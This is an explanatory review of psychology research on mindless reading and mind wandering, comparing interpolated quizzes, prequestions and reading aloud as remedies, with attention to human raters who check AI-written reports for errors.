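# Embedded questions, interpolated tests, reading aloud and incentives as remedies for mindless reading

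## What mindless reading is and how a remedy is judged

Psychologists call it mindless reading when the eyes, or the voice of someone reading aloud, continue through a text without the reader taking in its meaning. For example, someone a company pays to rate a long report written by an AI system can scroll through every page at an ordinary pace and take in only part of it, yet give a score that looks like any other. Companies use such ratings to judge and train their systems, so a flaw the rater read past without noticing can be recorded as sound work.

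The usual explanation for the lapse is mind wandering, which means thinking about something unrelated while still going through a text or lecture. Reichle, Reineberg and Schooler, in *Eye movements during mindless reading*, combine the two by defining mindless reading as the eyes moving across the page while the mind is on something unrelated. It helps to separate them, because a tired reader can finish a paragraph with nothing else in mind and still have no idea what it said, and a reader who is planning dinner may still notice a misspelt word. Researchers also disagree about what mind wandering is. Bonifacci, Viroli and colleagues (2023), in *The relationship between mind wandering and reading comprehension*, point out that some reserve the term for unintentional thoughts and others for thoughts that drift freely from topic to topic. In reading experiments, researchers mostly ask the simpler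 question of whether the reader's thoughts were on the text.

Researchers have tried several remedies:

- An interpolated test is a short quiz on the section just finished, which the reader or viewer takes before the next one begins.
- An adjunct question sits in the text itself, either before the passage it concerns (a prequestion) or after it (a postquestion).
- Reading aloud obliges the reader to produce every word, which prevents skipping, though the voice can run on without the mind.
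- Pay makes some of the reader's money depend on attention or performance.
- Goal instructions tell the reader what to read for or what standard to reach.

### How often readers drift, and what goes with it

*Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), cites research that puts mind wandering at around 20 to 40 per cent of reading time. *Task-unrelated thought during educational activities* (2022) pooled studies of lectures and other study tasks and found that students were off task about 30 per cent of the time. *Mind-wandering increases in frequency over time during task performance* (2025) drew on almost half a million answers from more than 10,000 people and confirmed that the rate rises as a task goes on, across many kinds of task.

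Some stray thoughts concern the task, such as wondering how many pages are left. The preprint *The Mind's Wanderlust*, which covers 28 samples, reports these 23 per cent of the time and unrelated thoughts 29 per cent of the time. Only the unrelated thoughts were associated with poorer learning.

Lapses are modestly correlated with poorer comprehension. Bonifacci and colleagues combined 73 correlations from 25 papers with 3,926 participants and found a pooled correlation of −0.21, on a scale where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 43 in 100 of the people who wander more than average will comprehend better than average, against 57 in 100 of those who wander less. The studies that asked about thoughts during reading gave −0.23, while questionnaires about a person's general tendency to daydream gave a figure close to zero, so drifting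 from the text at hand seems to be what matters. Other pooled estimates are a little stronger. *Task-unrelated thought during educational activities* gives −0.27 for learning in general, and Bonifacci and colleagues report that D'Mello and Mills (2021), in *Mind wandering during reading*, obtained −0.31 from a collection drawn mostly from their own laboratory.

The "cascade model" of the psychologist Jonathan Smallwood is a plausible explanation for the number. In this model, a reader whose attention has left the page processes the words poorly, so the sentences don't come together and the reader's understanding of the whole text has gaps. But the figures are correlations, and a dull or difficult text, or a reader's limited working memory (the capacity to hold several things in mind at once), could cause both the wandering and the poor score. *Mind wandering increases linearly with text difficulty*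 includes an exploratory analysis meant to separate these paths. Readers who wandered during a text did worse on its questions, but mind wandering did not account for 88.5 per cent of the harm that difficulty did to comprehension. If that holds more widely, a remedy that only kept readers' attention on the text would leave most of that harm in place.

### Four ways to measure a lapse

A thought probe interrupts a person to ask whether their mind was on the material just before. Their rate of mind wandering is the share of probes they answer with "no". In *Motivating meta-awareness of mind wandering*, Zedelius, Broadway and Schooler (2015) interrupted each reader of a short story twelve times, at unpredictable points at least 200 words apart. The method catches lapses that readers had not noticed, but it depends on their honesty. Shelat and Schooler (2026) note in their review, *The Costs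 and Benefits of Mind-Wandering*, that people who care more about making a good impression admit to less mind wandering. Paid raters have an additional reason to underreport their lapses.

Self-catching means noticing and reporting one's own lapse without being asked, usually by pressing a key. Zedelius and colleagues observe that readers typically catch only a small part of their lapses this way. The count is hard to interpret on its own, because a reader who presses the key more often may be drifting more or getting better at noticing. Researchers therefore tend to collect probe responses as well.

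Tests given after the reading measure what readers understood and remember. Bonifacci and colleagues pooled 73 correlations, 61 of which used multiple-choice questions. Comprehension and memory tests don't rely on readers' reports of their own mental state, but readers can answer some questions from general knowledge or by guessing, and a test covers only the points its writer thought to ask about.

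Error detection is finding a flaw in the text, such as a typing error, a falsehood or a contradiction. Experimenters measure it by planting errors and counting how many the reader reports. Schad, Nuthmann and Engbert (2012), in *Your mind wanders weakly, your mind wanders deeply*, used this method to measure mindless reading. They advertised the session as "relaxed reading", sat thirty German high-school students in an easy chair, and gave them fifty stories from elementary-school textbooks, about 17,500 words with 48 planted errors. The students were told to press the space bar when they noticed an error. They missed 39 per cent of the errors in the first half of the session and 44 per cent in the second, even though the texts were easy and they knew to expect errors.

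A raw count of errors found can mislead, since a reader who flags everything will find them all. Schad and colleagues therefore included sentences without errors and counted false alarms, which came to 7 and 3 per cent. Signal detection theory combines the two rates into one score, called sensitivity:

sensitivity = z(share of errors flagged) − z(share of sound sentences flagged)

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely scores spread). A rater who flags 60 per cent of the errors and 5 per cent of the sound sentences scores about 1.9. A rater who flags 80 per cent of the errors but also 40 per cent of the sound sentences scores only about 1.1.

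How often students noticed an error also depended on its kind. In the first half of the session, they noticed sentences that clashed with common knowledge more readily than contradictions between neighbouring sentences. In the second half, they were best at spotting made-up words and worst at spotting sentences whose nouns had been swapped. Schad and colleagues take this as evidence that attention fades in degrees, so that a reader can still process single words after ceasing to combine them into meaning. The eye-tracking data fit that account. In the fourteen words before an error they missed, students' eyes did not linger as usual at the ends of sentences and phrases, where readers pause to combine what they have read.

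This result is awkward for people rating AI-written reports, where contradictions and false statements matter far more than nonsense words. Raters also have a harder task than the readers in the study, because Schad and colleagues designed their errors so that an attentive reader would be unlikely to miss them. A wrong date in a fluent report looks just like a right one, and a rater may read the sentence with full attention and still miss the error because they don't know the correct date or have no reason to check.

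### When the measures disagree

Each measure captures something different, so a remedy can improve one without changing the others. In an invented example, two hundred raters read the same twelve-page report, in which the experimenters have planted ten errors. Half of them read straight through, and the other half answer a short quiz after every second page.

| Measure | No quizzes | Quizzes |
|---|---|---|
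| Probes answered "not on the text" | 36% | 24% |
| Lapses self-caught, per reader | 4 | 4 |
| Score on a final comprehension test | 70% | 70% |
| Planted errors found, out of 10 | 4 | 4 |

Quizzes could easily reduce mindless reading as measured by thought probes without helping readers find more errors. The quiz questions cover the report's main claims, so people read for those claims, which the report repeats often enough that readers without quizzes learn them too. Finding a percentage that does not match its table, or a date that conflicts with an earlier page, requires comparing one passage with another, and no quiz question prompts that.

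The experiment by Zedelius and colleagues, which used all four measures, had a similar result. Readers answered probes, pressed a key when they caught their own lapses, tried to detect 28 planted passages of gibberish and answered 36 comprehension questions at the end. Those who expected a bonus for accurately reporting their own lapses caught themselves more often than readers without one, but were no better at detecting the gibberish. The gibberish result is limited evidence for two reasons. The story was written for seven-year-olds, and the average reader in every group missed fewer than two of the 28 passages, which left almost no room for improvement. The text also appeared one word at a time, so readers who noticed a lapse could not go back and reread what they had missed. Zedelius and colleagues think that self-catching might well help where rereading is possible, as it is for most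 raters.

Other measures can also change separately. Shelat and Schooler describe a lecture experiment in which fellow viewers who looked inattentive increased mind wandering without lowering test scores. The experimenters attributed this result to a weak test. In *Demotivated, but still attentive*, a hard-to-read typeface lowered people's motivation but changed neither mind wandering nor comprehension.

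### Effect size and the comparison group

To compare remedies across such different scales, researchers convert results into an effect size, written d, or g when it includes a correction for small samples. It is the difference between two groups in units of their standard deviation:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

In the invented case the quizzes lowered mind wandering by 12 percentage points. If the standard deviation among raters is 24 points, d is 0.5. By convention, a d of about 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. A d of 0.5 means that about 69 in 100 people in the better group beat the average of the other group. For error detection, with a standard deviation of two errors, a d of 0.5 would mean finding one more error out of ten. Whether that justifies the extra time depends on how serious a missed error would be. Small experiments also miss real effects.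 With 25 people in each group, about the size of the groups in the bonus experiment, a study has a good chance (80 per cent) of detecting an effect only if d is as large as 0.8. A study of that size that finds no difference therefore doesn't rule out a useful effect.

An effect size also depends on what the comparison group did. The readers with quizzes had a pause every two pages, another encounter with the content, some extra minutes, and the effort of recalling what they had read. If the comparison group reads on without interruption, any of these could account for the benefit. Giving that group a break of equal length rules out the pause and the extra minutes as explanations. A restudy control goes further by showing people the quiz content with the answers, so the main remaining difference is whether they had to recall it themselves. The same quiz might correctly be given an effect size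 of 0.5 against uninterrupted reading and 0.1 against restudy.

Someone designing a rating interface may not much care which part of a remedy helps, but some parts take much more effort to provide than others. If a break is enough, nobody needs to write quiz questions for every report. The other remedies need equally careful comparisons. Reading aloud takes longer than reading silently, so a fair test has to account for the extra time, and a bonus for good work has to be compared with the same money paid regardless of performance.

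A rater's usefulness depends mostly on the errors they find. Most experiments on remedies for mindless reading measured mind wandering or learning, and relatively few planted errors in the text and counted how many readers found. Each remedy is therefore judged on how much it reduces mind wandering and, separately, on whether it makes readers more likely to notice errors in the text.

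## Quizzes during lectures: experiments that sampled viewers' thoughts

The experiments that most directly test whether quizzes reduce mind wandering used recorded lectures. A video runs at the same speed for everyone, so an experimenter can stop it at fixed points for a quiz and ask viewers about their thoughts while it plays. *Interpolated memory tests reduce mind wandering and improve learning of online lectures* (Szpunar, Khan and Schacter, 2013) set the pattern for later studies.

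### A statistics lecture in four parts

Szpunar, Khan and Schacter showed Harvard undergraduates a 21-minute introduction to statistics, cut into four parts of about five and a half minutes. Every student had the slides and could write notes on them. After each part, everyone did arithmetic for a minute, then spent two minutes either taking a quiz on that part (six short questions, such as how a population relates to a sample) or doing more arithmetic. The experimenters told the students that a computer would choose between quiz and arithmetic at random, and that a final test would cover the whole lecture.

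In fact they had fixed the schedules in advance. The tested group took a quiz after every part, and the nontested group took one only after the fourth. Both groups therefore answered the same questions about the fourth part soon after watching it, and differed only in whether they had taken quizzes on the first three. If the tested group does better on the fourth part, the earlier quizzes probably helped that group learn material the quizzes did not cover. Psychologists call this the forward testing effect, in which being tested on earlier material improves the learning of new material.

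In the first experiment, with 32 students, the tested group correctly answered 84 per cent of the questions on the fourth part, and the nontested group 59 per cent. The tested students also said afterwards that their minds had wandered less, with a median rating of 4 against 5 on a seven-point scale. Such ratings depend on people remembering their lapses, many of which they never noticed.

Szpunar and colleagues therefore used thought probes in their second experiment, with 48 students. Once in each part, at an unpredictable moment, an experimenter in the room asked aloud whether the students were mind wandering, and they marked yes or no on paper while the video kept playing. The experiment also added a restudy control group, which spent the same two minutes after each of the first three parts studying the questions with their answers.

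| | Tested | Restudy | Nontested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes answered "yes" | 19% | 39% | 41% |
| Slides on which students added notes | 24% | 9% | 7% |
| Score on the last part of the lecture | 89% | 65% | 70% |

The restudy group did no better than the nontested group on any of these measures, so a second look at the main points does not explain why the tested students did better. The pause does not explain it either, since all three groups had breaks of the same length. Compared with restudy, the quizzes reduced mind wandering (d = 1.05) and raised scores on the last part (d = 1.06), both large effects by the usual convention.

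Tested students reported less anxiety about the final test than the other two groups and found the lecture less mentally taxing. Some of that relief probably came from having already answered all 24 quiz questions, which the final test repeated. A paid rater with no exam ahead wouldn't have that reassurance.

These striking results come from very few people. Each group had 16 students who answered four probes each, for 64 answers per group. The tested group gave 12 "yes" answers, the restudy group 25 and the nontested group 26, so the whole effect on mind wandering, measured against restudy, is a difference of 13 answers. One probe in four also came during the first part, before anyone had taken a quiz. With 16 students per group, a difference must reach a d of about 0.7 to be statistically significant by the usual convention (chance alone would produce a difference that large less than one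 time in twenty). Any significant effect in a study this small will therefore look large, even if the true effect is modest. The d of 1.05 may also be too high, because the test statistic that Szpunar and colleagues report for the comparison (t = 2.34) converts to a d of about 0.83 by the standard formula.

Note-taking makes the result harder to interpret. Students who expect a quiz may write more down, and writing notes may be what keeps their minds on the lecture. If so, a quiz would do much less for someone who has no way or no reason to take notes.

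### A longer lecture and a finer question

*Interpolated Testing Influences Focused Attention and Improves Integration of Information* (Jing, Szpunar and Schacter, 2016) repeated the comparison with a 40-minute sociology lecture on public health in the twentieth century, divided into eight parts. In each of two experiments, the researchers analysed data from 36 students from Harvard and Boston University, 18 per group. They had calculated that 16 per group would be enough, assuming an effect size of 1.05 for mind wandering. If the true effect size was 0.83, they needed about 24 per group.

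For the quizzes here, the tested students had two and a half minutes after each part to write down whatever they could remember, while the restudy group spent the same time going over the slides and their own notes. Eight probes, one per part, appeared on the screen with the sound of a bell.

In the first experiment, the two groups hardly differed in mind wandering. Tested students answered "yes" to 21 per cent of the probes and restudy students to 24 per cent (d = 0.15). But tested students recalled much more after the last part, with an average of 8.2 correct points compared with 4.6 for restudy students (d of about 1.5). On the final test of the whole lecture, the averages were 23.9 and 14.2. Quizzes can evidently improve learning a lot without reducing the number of lapses that viewers report.

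Jing and colleagues suggest that the lecture may have been interesting enough to hold people's attention anyway. This is plausible, because mind wandering was more common in other lecture studies. *Enhancing Attention and Memory During Video-Recorded Lectures*, by Schacter and Szpunar, describes experiments in which viewers of hour-long recorded lectures were mind wandering at around 40 per cent of the probes. In one classics lecture, the rate rose from 30 per cent in the first half to 61 per cent in the second. The restudy group's rate was 24 per cent, so there was much less mind wandering for quizzes to reduce.

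Mind wandering did seem to affect the two groups differently. Among restudy students, those who wandered more recalled much less at the end (a correlation of −0.70), while among tested students there was no clear relation (0.10). One possible explanation is the wording of the probe. Jing and colleagues asked students to say "yes" whenever they were thinking about something other than what the lecturer was discussing at that moment. A student connecting the present point with one from ten minutes earlier therefore had to say "yes", just like a student planning the weekend.

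The second experiment therefore offered five answers to the probe: what the professor was saying right now, something from an earlier part of the lecture, the lecture's relation to the student's own life, something unrelated, and zoning out. The two groups again had thoughts other than what the professor was saying about equally often, on 23 per cent of probes in the tested group and 25 per cent in the restudy group, but the kinds of thoughts differed. Tested students reported other thoughts about the lecture on 20 per cent of probes, against 10 per cent for restudy students, and unrelated thoughts or zoning out on 3 per cent, against 15 per cent. Students who had more thoughts about the lecture did better on the final test, and students who had more unrelated thoughts did worse.

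If the pattern is real, a remedy may not need to prevent every lapse in attention to the text. A rater who stops following a sentence because it reminds them of a claim on page three has technically drifted, but may be doing what the job requires. The counts are again very small, though. Each group gave 144 answers, and unrelated thoughts and zoning out made up 4 answers in one group and 21 in the other.

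Jing and colleagues also measured how well students connected the parts of the lecture. At the final test, students saw 16 of the slides one at a time and had a minute on each to say what they remembered and how the slide related to others. Tested students recalled more correct points from other slides, 12.8 against 4.7 in the first experiment and 8.4 against 3.0 in the second. This is perhaps the most encouraging result from recorded lectures for people who check long reports, since a reader can spot a contradiction between distant pages only by remembering the earlier claim. But remembering that two passages are related is easier than noticing that they conflict, and the lecture contained no planted conflicts.

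In the second experiment, tested students took notes on about the same share of slides as restudy students (57 and 61 per cent) but still learned far more. Note-taking therefore can't be the whole reason quizzes help people learn, although it could still be part of the reason their minds wander less.

### Two hundred students and a smaller effect

In *Interpolated testing and content pretesting as interventions to reduce task-unrelated thoughts*, Welhaf, Phillips and colleagues (2022) tried to repeat the result with groups about five times as large. They recruited students at the University of North Carolina at Greensboro, a state university whose students are more varied than Harvard's, and excluded anyone who had taken a statistics course. The remaining 195 people watched a 52-minute statistics lecture in five blocks.

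Each block ended with six questions, at twenty seconds each. Half the students answered them, and the other half saw the same questions with the answers highlighted. Students received no feedback and could not take notes, so note-taking could not explain any effect on attention. At fifteen probes, students reported what they had just been thinking about by choosing one of seven answers. Welhaf and colleagues counted four of these as unrelated to the task: everyday concerns, daydreams, one's current state (such as sleepy or hungry) and anything that fitted no other category.

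Tested students reported unrelated thoughts at 40 per cent of the probes and restudy students at 47 per cent. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.046), with an effect size of d = 0.29. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen restudy student would have a higher rate of mind wandering than a randomly chosen tested student 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if quizzes had no effect. Over a 52-minute lecture, seven percentage points amount to between three and four minutes of attention, gained by spending ten minutes on quizzes. The restudy group spent those ten minutes reading the answers.

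Welhaf and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, in this case that quizzes change mind wandering and that they do not. They treated a value above 3 as modest evidence for an effect and a value below a third as modest evidence against one. Theirs was 0.99, so the data favoured neither hypothesis. The result depends partly on how large an effect the researchers considered likely beforehand. Because earlier experiments had reported large effects, they allowed for large ones, which somewhat lowers the Bayes factor when the effect is small. A narrower expectation would probably have raised it a little, though hardly enough to settle the question.

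The timing is consistent with a real effect, because the groups differed only after the first block, which came before any quiz. When Welhaf and colleagues left out that block, the mind-wandering rates were 42 and 51 per cent, d rose to 0.33 and the Bayes factor rose to 1.78. Mind wandering increased in both groups as the lecture went on, and the quizzes did not slow the increase.

The quizzes did not improve learning, and the two groups did equally well on the final test. The Bayes factor of 0.17 means that the data were about six times as likely if quizzes had no effect as if they had one. Welhaf and colleagues list several features of their design that could have hidden a benefit. The final test came soon after the lecture, its questions differed from those in the quizzes, and the students got no feedback and could not take notes.

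A small drop in mind wandering would change test scores too little for this study to detect reliably. In this sample, the correlation between students' unrelated thoughts and their final scores was −0.39. Even if that correlation were entirely causal, lowering mind wandering by 0.29 standard deviations would raise scores by only about 0.11 standard deviations (0.29 × 0.39), and a study of this size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 or more. The large learning gains at Harvard and Boston University must therefore have come mostly from something other than reduced mind wandering, such as better connections between parts of the lecture, better notes, or practice at recalling.

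Welhaf and colleagues also did not replicate two other results from the public health lecture. Quizzes did not increase thoughts about other parts of the lecture (15 per cent of probes in the tested group and about the same in the restudy group). The link between mind-wandering and poor scores was equally strong in both groups (−0.40), so there was no sign that quizzes protect students' scores from the effects of mind-wandering. Szpunar and colleagues had found no such protection either.

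| Experiment | Students per group | Probes per student | Off task, quizzes | Off task, restudy | d for mind wandering | d for learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szpunar and colleagues, second experiment | 16 | 4 | 19% | 39% | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| Jing and colleagues, first experiment | 18 | 8 | 21% | 24% | 0.15 | 1.54 |
| Jing and colleagues, second experiment | 18 | 8 | 3% | 15% | 0.90 | 1.57 |
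| Welhaf and colleagues | 96 to 99 | 15 | 40% | 47% | 0.29 | −0.07 |

In the table, a positive d favours the quizzes. The learning figures are for the last part of the lecture, except for Welhaf and colleagues, who tested the whole lecture. The off-task rates for Jing and colleagues' second experiment count only unrelated thoughts and zoning out.

The four effects on mind wandering average roughly 0.4 standard deviations when weighted by the size of the experiments, with about two thirds of the weight coming from Welhaf and colleagues. The small experiments were more likely to overestimate the effect, for the reason given above, so an estimate nearer 0.3 is safer. Welhaf and colleagues conclude that the benefit may be too small or fragile to be of much use in real teaching. They also note that the experiments differ in almost everything, from the topic to the difficulty of the quizzes, and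 that students at selective universities may be more alike, which makes the same difference look larger in standard deviations.

### Questions before the lecture

Pan, Schmitt and colleagues (2020), in *Pretesting Reduces Mind Wandering and Enhances Learning During Online Lectures*, tested prequestions using a 26-minute lecture on signal detection theory, divided into four parts. Before each part, one group spent four minutes answering four multiple-choice questions about the upcoming material, mostly by guessing, while a control group spent four minutes on algebra. After each part, everyone rated their attention to it from 0 to 100.

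In the first experiment, 105 students in a laboratory rated their attention at 67 on average with prequestions and 59 with algebra (d = 0.39). In the second, 143 students took part online, and some of them answered all 16 questions before the lecture began. Average attention was 67 with questions before each part, 71 with all of them at the start and 50 with algebra. Pan and colleagues had expected questions spread through the lecture to work better, but the difference between the two arrangements was not significant. If this result holds, it is useful for interface designers, because a list of questions at the top is much easier to provide than a series of interruptions.

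There are three reasons to be careful with this result. People rated their attention over five or six minutes in retrospect, which is a cruder measure than a probe in the moment. Viewers who recognised the answers to their questions during the lecture may have felt more attentive for that reason alone. No group simply watched the video, so the algebra may have caused some of the gap.

Welhaf and colleagues tested prequestions in the same experiment as their quizzes, and found no effect on unrelated thoughts or final scores. Before the lecture, half of their students answered ten questions on its content, and the other half answered ten on statistical topics it did not cover. The rate of unrelated thoughts was 43 per cent in the first group and 44 per cent in the second.

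The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because everyone in Welhaf and colleagues' experiment answered prequestions. Both groups had therefore just discovered how little statistics they knew. If that discovery makes people pay attention, it would have affected both groups equally, whereas in Pan and colleagues' experiments it would have affected only the prequestion groups. Welhaf and colleagues' experiment does count against the idea that prequestions keep people attentive by telling them which facts to look out for. Their lecture was also twice as long as Pan and colleagues', and viewers may have forgotten the questions by the time the answers came.

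The benefit to learning varied between experiments. In Pan and colleagues' first experiment, it appeared only on questions that viewers had already seen (83 per cent right, against 72 for the control group), not on new questions about the same lecture (75 against 72). In the online experiment, viewers also did better on new questions. If the first result is closer to the truth, a list of questions at the top of a report would help a rater check those points but do little for the rest.

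### Why a quiz might help with what comes next

*Interpolated Retrieval of Relevant Material, Not Irrelevant Material, Enhances New Learning* (2025) traces the forward testing effect to a 1974 experiment by Tulving and Watkins. People learned a list of word pairs and then a second list in which the same first words had new partners. Old pairs normally interfere with learning new ones, which psychologists call proactive interference, but people tested on the first list before studying the second learned the second one better. Researchers have since found the effect with faces and names and with prose. Szpunar and colleagues describe an experiment with five word lists in which students tested after every list learned the last one twice as well as students tested only at the end.

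In the meta-analysis *Retrieval potentiates new learning*, Chan, Meissner and Davis (2018) sorted the explanations into four groups. Three overlapping ideas matter most for lectures.

One explanation, the strategy change account, is that a quiz changes how people study. It shows them what kind of question to expect and what they have failed to take in, so they put more effort into the next part or organise the material better. On this account, restudy does less because reading an answer doesn't show people what they failed to learn. Welhaf and colleagues favour a version in which people turn their attention back to the lecture when they discover they have learned less than they thought.

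Another idea is that people associate what they learn with their mental context, or background state of mind, and that recalling something shifts this context. Material from before and after the quiz is then linked to different contexts, so the two interfere less with each other. On this context change account, what people recall hardly matters. Remembering one's childhood home should help too, and in some word-list experiments it has.

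The third idea is that people pay attention when they expect a quiz. Schacter and Szpunar attribute part of the benefit to this expectation. In these lecture experiments, everyone heard at the outset that a quiz might follow any part. By the fourth part, however, tested students had taken three quizzes in a row and nontested students none, so the tested students had more reason to expect another.

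These accounts imply different interface designs. If a shift in mental context is enough, the designer can interrupt readers with the same unrelated task every time. If the benefit depends on people finding out what they missed, a person or a system has to write questions about each text.

*Interpolated Retrieval of Relevant Material, Not Irrelevant Material, Enhances New Learning* compared these possibilities directly. In the laboratory, 249 students watched a 15-minute lecture on statistics or physics in three parts, without taking notes. After each of the first two parts, four groups spent three minutes on different activities. One group answered six questions on the part just finished, without feedback. Another read six review slides with the same information. A third wrote about their childhood home after one part and a memorable holiday after the other. The fourth listed as many examples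 as they could of categories such as furniture or vegetables. Then everyone took the same test on the third part.

Students who had answered questions on the lecture got 60 per cent right on that test, compared with 44 per cent for students who had read review slides (d = 0.64). Those who had written about home and holidays got 52 per cent, which was not significantly better than review (p = 0.078), and listing examples brought no significant gain either. In a second experiment, with 246 people online, again only recalling the lecture helped.

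This counts against context change as the main explanation, though less decisively than the title suggests. In the laboratory, the group that wrote about home and holidays scored halfway between the other two. Calculated from the reported averages and spreads, its shortfall against the students who recalled the lecture would not be statistically significant either, so unrelated recall may help a little. The experimenters also found that people who wrote more about their memories, or listed more examples, tended to do better on the final test, even after allowing for how seriously they said they had taken the experiment. They see this as some support for context change but rightly urge caution, since people who can list many animals in a minute may just have good memories. They favour a combination of context change and strategy change.

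The comparison does not separate the effect of changed study habits from that of expecting a quiz. Everyone was told that the computer might choose quiz questions or review slides, but only the students who answered questions on the lecture had taken two quizzes before the third part. The experiment also had no thought probes, so it does not show whether relevant recall improved learning by reducing mind wandering or in some other way.

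### From a video to a page

The lecture ran at a fixed pace in all of these experiments. Welhaf and colleagues' viewers could not pause or rewind, which the researchers acknowledge may have increased both mind wandering and the harm it did. A viewer whose attention lapses during such a lecture misses that content, whereas a reader can go back.

This difference could make quizzes either more or less useful to readers than to lecture viewers. Readers who can repair their own lapses may have less to gain from quizzes. But a quiz that exposes a gap is more useful to someone who can act on it, and experiments with self-paced study have found that people spend longer on new material after a test. Viewers can't do that when a lecture plays at a fixed speed, so lecture experiments may miss one of the main benefits of quizzes for readers. They would also miss the extra time readers take over each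 report when they slow down after a quiz, which a company that pays raters by the hour would want to know.

Readers can also look up the answers. Szpunar and colleagues had an experimenter make sure the lecture notes were out of sight during every quiz, because the students were supposed to recall the answers from memory. A rater with the report still open can search for the relevant sentence instead, which may make the quiz more like restudy. An interface could hide the text while the question is showing, but this would annoy people whose job is to consult it.

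## Reading aloud or silently: experiments that sampled readers' thoughts

Reading aloud is easier to build into an interface than a quiz, because nobody has to write questions and the text can stay on the screen. It might also keep readers' minds on the text. Two teams of psychologists tested this with thought probes at about the same time and got opposite results. No later experiment seems to have repeated the comparison.

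### Two experiments that disagree

For *The way we encounter reading material influences how frequently we mind wander*, Varao Sousa, Carriere and Smilek (2013) recruited 235 students at the University of Waterloo in Canada and analysed data from 211. They collected the data in two samples to see whether the results would repeat. Each student was given three extracts of about 1,800 words from Bill Bryson's popular science book *A Short History of Nearly Everything*. They read one aloud, read one silently and listened to Bryson reading one while they looked at a blank screen. During each extract, they answered up to ten probes about whether they had just been mind wandering, and afterwards they answered ten true-or-false questions.

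Students reported mind wandering at 51 per cent of probes when listening, 36 per cent when reading silently and about 24 per cent when reading aloud. The rate was lower for reading aloud than for silent reading by 10 percentage points in one sample and 14 in the other, and both differences were statistically significant.

In *Thinking one thing, saying another* (2013), Franklin, Mooneyham and colleagues had 74 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, read an abridged Sherlock Holmes story of about 5,000 words, one sentence at a time. Half read it aloud into a headset microphone and half read it silently. Those who read aloud reported mind wandering at 32 per cent of probes, compared with 21 per cent for silent readers (d = 0.52).

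| | Varao Sousa and colleagues | Franklin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Each student read both ways | Separate groups |
| Readers | 211 | 37 per group |
| Text | Popular science, 1,800 words each way | Detective story, 5,000 words |
| Display | One page at a time | One sentence at a time |
| Off task, reading aloud | About 24% | 32% |
| Off task, reading silently | 36% | 21% |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The 95 per cent confidence intervals (roughly, the range of true differences that fit the data) run from 4 to 16 points less mind wandering when reading aloud in one Waterloo sample, and from 9 to 19 points less in the other. The interval for Franklin and colleagues, calculated from the reported averages and spreads, runs from about 1 to 21 points more. Because that interval only just excludes zero, their result is better evidence that reading aloud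 didn't reduce their readers' mind wandering than that it increased it.

Neither team found a significant effect on test scores. Franklin and colleagues' students got 57 per cent of 23 multiple-choice questions right after reading aloud and 54 per cent after reading silently. At Waterloo, scores were also two or three points higher after reading aloud. A modest drop in mind wandering would be expected to raise scores by only about this much because, as in the lecture experiments, the link between lapses and scores is weak (a correlation of about −0.3 among the silent readers at Waterloo).

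Franklin and colleagues' students also spent 14 per cent longer on each sentence when reading aloud (5.4 seconds) than when reading silently (4.8 seconds). Franklin and colleagues suggest that the extra time might have helped comprehension if the extra mind wandering had not cancelled it out. Their figures roughly fit this, since multiplying the time per sentence by the share of probes at which readers were on task gives 3.7 seconds of attentive reading per sentence aloud and 3.8 silently.

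The extra time that reading aloud takes may be greater in ordinary reading, because someone reading silently from a full page can speed up or skim. At Waterloo, some silent readers finished so quickly that they did not reach all ten probes.

### What could explain the disagreement

The two experiments' results differ mostly in the silent readers, whose mind-wandering rates were 15 points apart, compared with about 8 points for reading aloud. Franklin and colleagues' silent readers were following a detective story and pressed a key about every five seconds, which may have kept them unusually attentive. If so, reading aloud had few lapses to prevent, which could explain why it didn't help, but not why it did worse than silent reading.

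Varao Sousa and colleagues, who learned of the other experiment while their own paper was under review, suggest that showing one sentence at a time is particularly bad for reading aloud because it breaks the rhythm of speech and leaves gaps in which the mind can drift. Readers might also notice how odd they sound and report that thought as mind wandering.

Varao Sousa and colleagues also point out that their students read both ways, whereas each of Franklin and colleagues' participants read only one way. Someone who does both may treat reading aloud as the version that demands concentration, or may guess that the experimenters expect it to help and answer the probes accordingly. To check, Varao Sousa and colleagues compared only the students who began by reading aloud with those who began by reading silently. The difference was not significant in either sample, with 71 students left in one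 and 70 in the other.

That check is fairly weak. With about 35 readers per group and a similar spread to Franklin and colleagues' data, a difference has to reach about 10 points to be significant. If the true difference were 12 points, it would fail to reach significance in both samples about one time in eight, or more often if readers varied more. So the check may have missed a real benefit, but it is also possible that much of the benefit depends on people doing both.

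The effect of reading aloud could also depend on the text. A reader may have to think about how to pronounce the names and technical terms in a science book, while a practised reader can voice a story with little effort. *In pursuit of off-task thought* (Thomson, Besner and Smilek, 2013) reports high rates of mind wandering among people reading single items aloud. Rates were lower in conditions where people took longer to start speaking and made more errors, which suggests that speaking reduces mind wandering mainly when it is difficult.

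One experiment could test most of these explanations. Each reader would get two texts of the same kind, one to read aloud and one to read silently, in random order. Half the readers would see full pages and half would see single sentences. The experimenters could compare different people using the first text alone, or compare each person's reading aloud with their silent reading using both texts. Suppose that reading aloud lowers mind wandering by 12 points with full pages and makes no difference with single sentences. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that contrast from the first text alone, the experimenters would need about 100 readers in each of the four groups. They could add a second set of texts to compare stories with factual prose.

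The probes should also offer several answers, as they did in Jing and colleagues' second lecture experiment. Under Varao Sousa and colleagues' definition, worrying about a mispronounced word would count as mind wandering. A separate answer for thoughts about one's own voice would show how much of the mind wandering during reading aloud consists of such thoughts.

### How a voice could help or hurt

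Varao Sousa and colleagues explain their result by how much of the body each activity involves. Listening needs only the ears, silent reading needs eye movements, and reading aloud needs eye movements and speech. More physical involvement might make the task harder and leave less capacity for other thoughts. It might also help readers notice that they have drifted, because they can easily hear when their voice stops.

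Franklin and colleagues give reasons to expect that reading aloud could increase mind wandering. People seem to notice their own lapses partly through inner speech, such as a silent "I'm not following this". Reading aloud occupies the phonological loop, the mental system that holds and rehearses speech, so readers may notice fewer lapses and stay in each one longer. It may also make people self-conscious, and thoughts about oneself tend to lead to mind wandering. Skilled readers may also turn print into speech so automatically that it takes very little attention.

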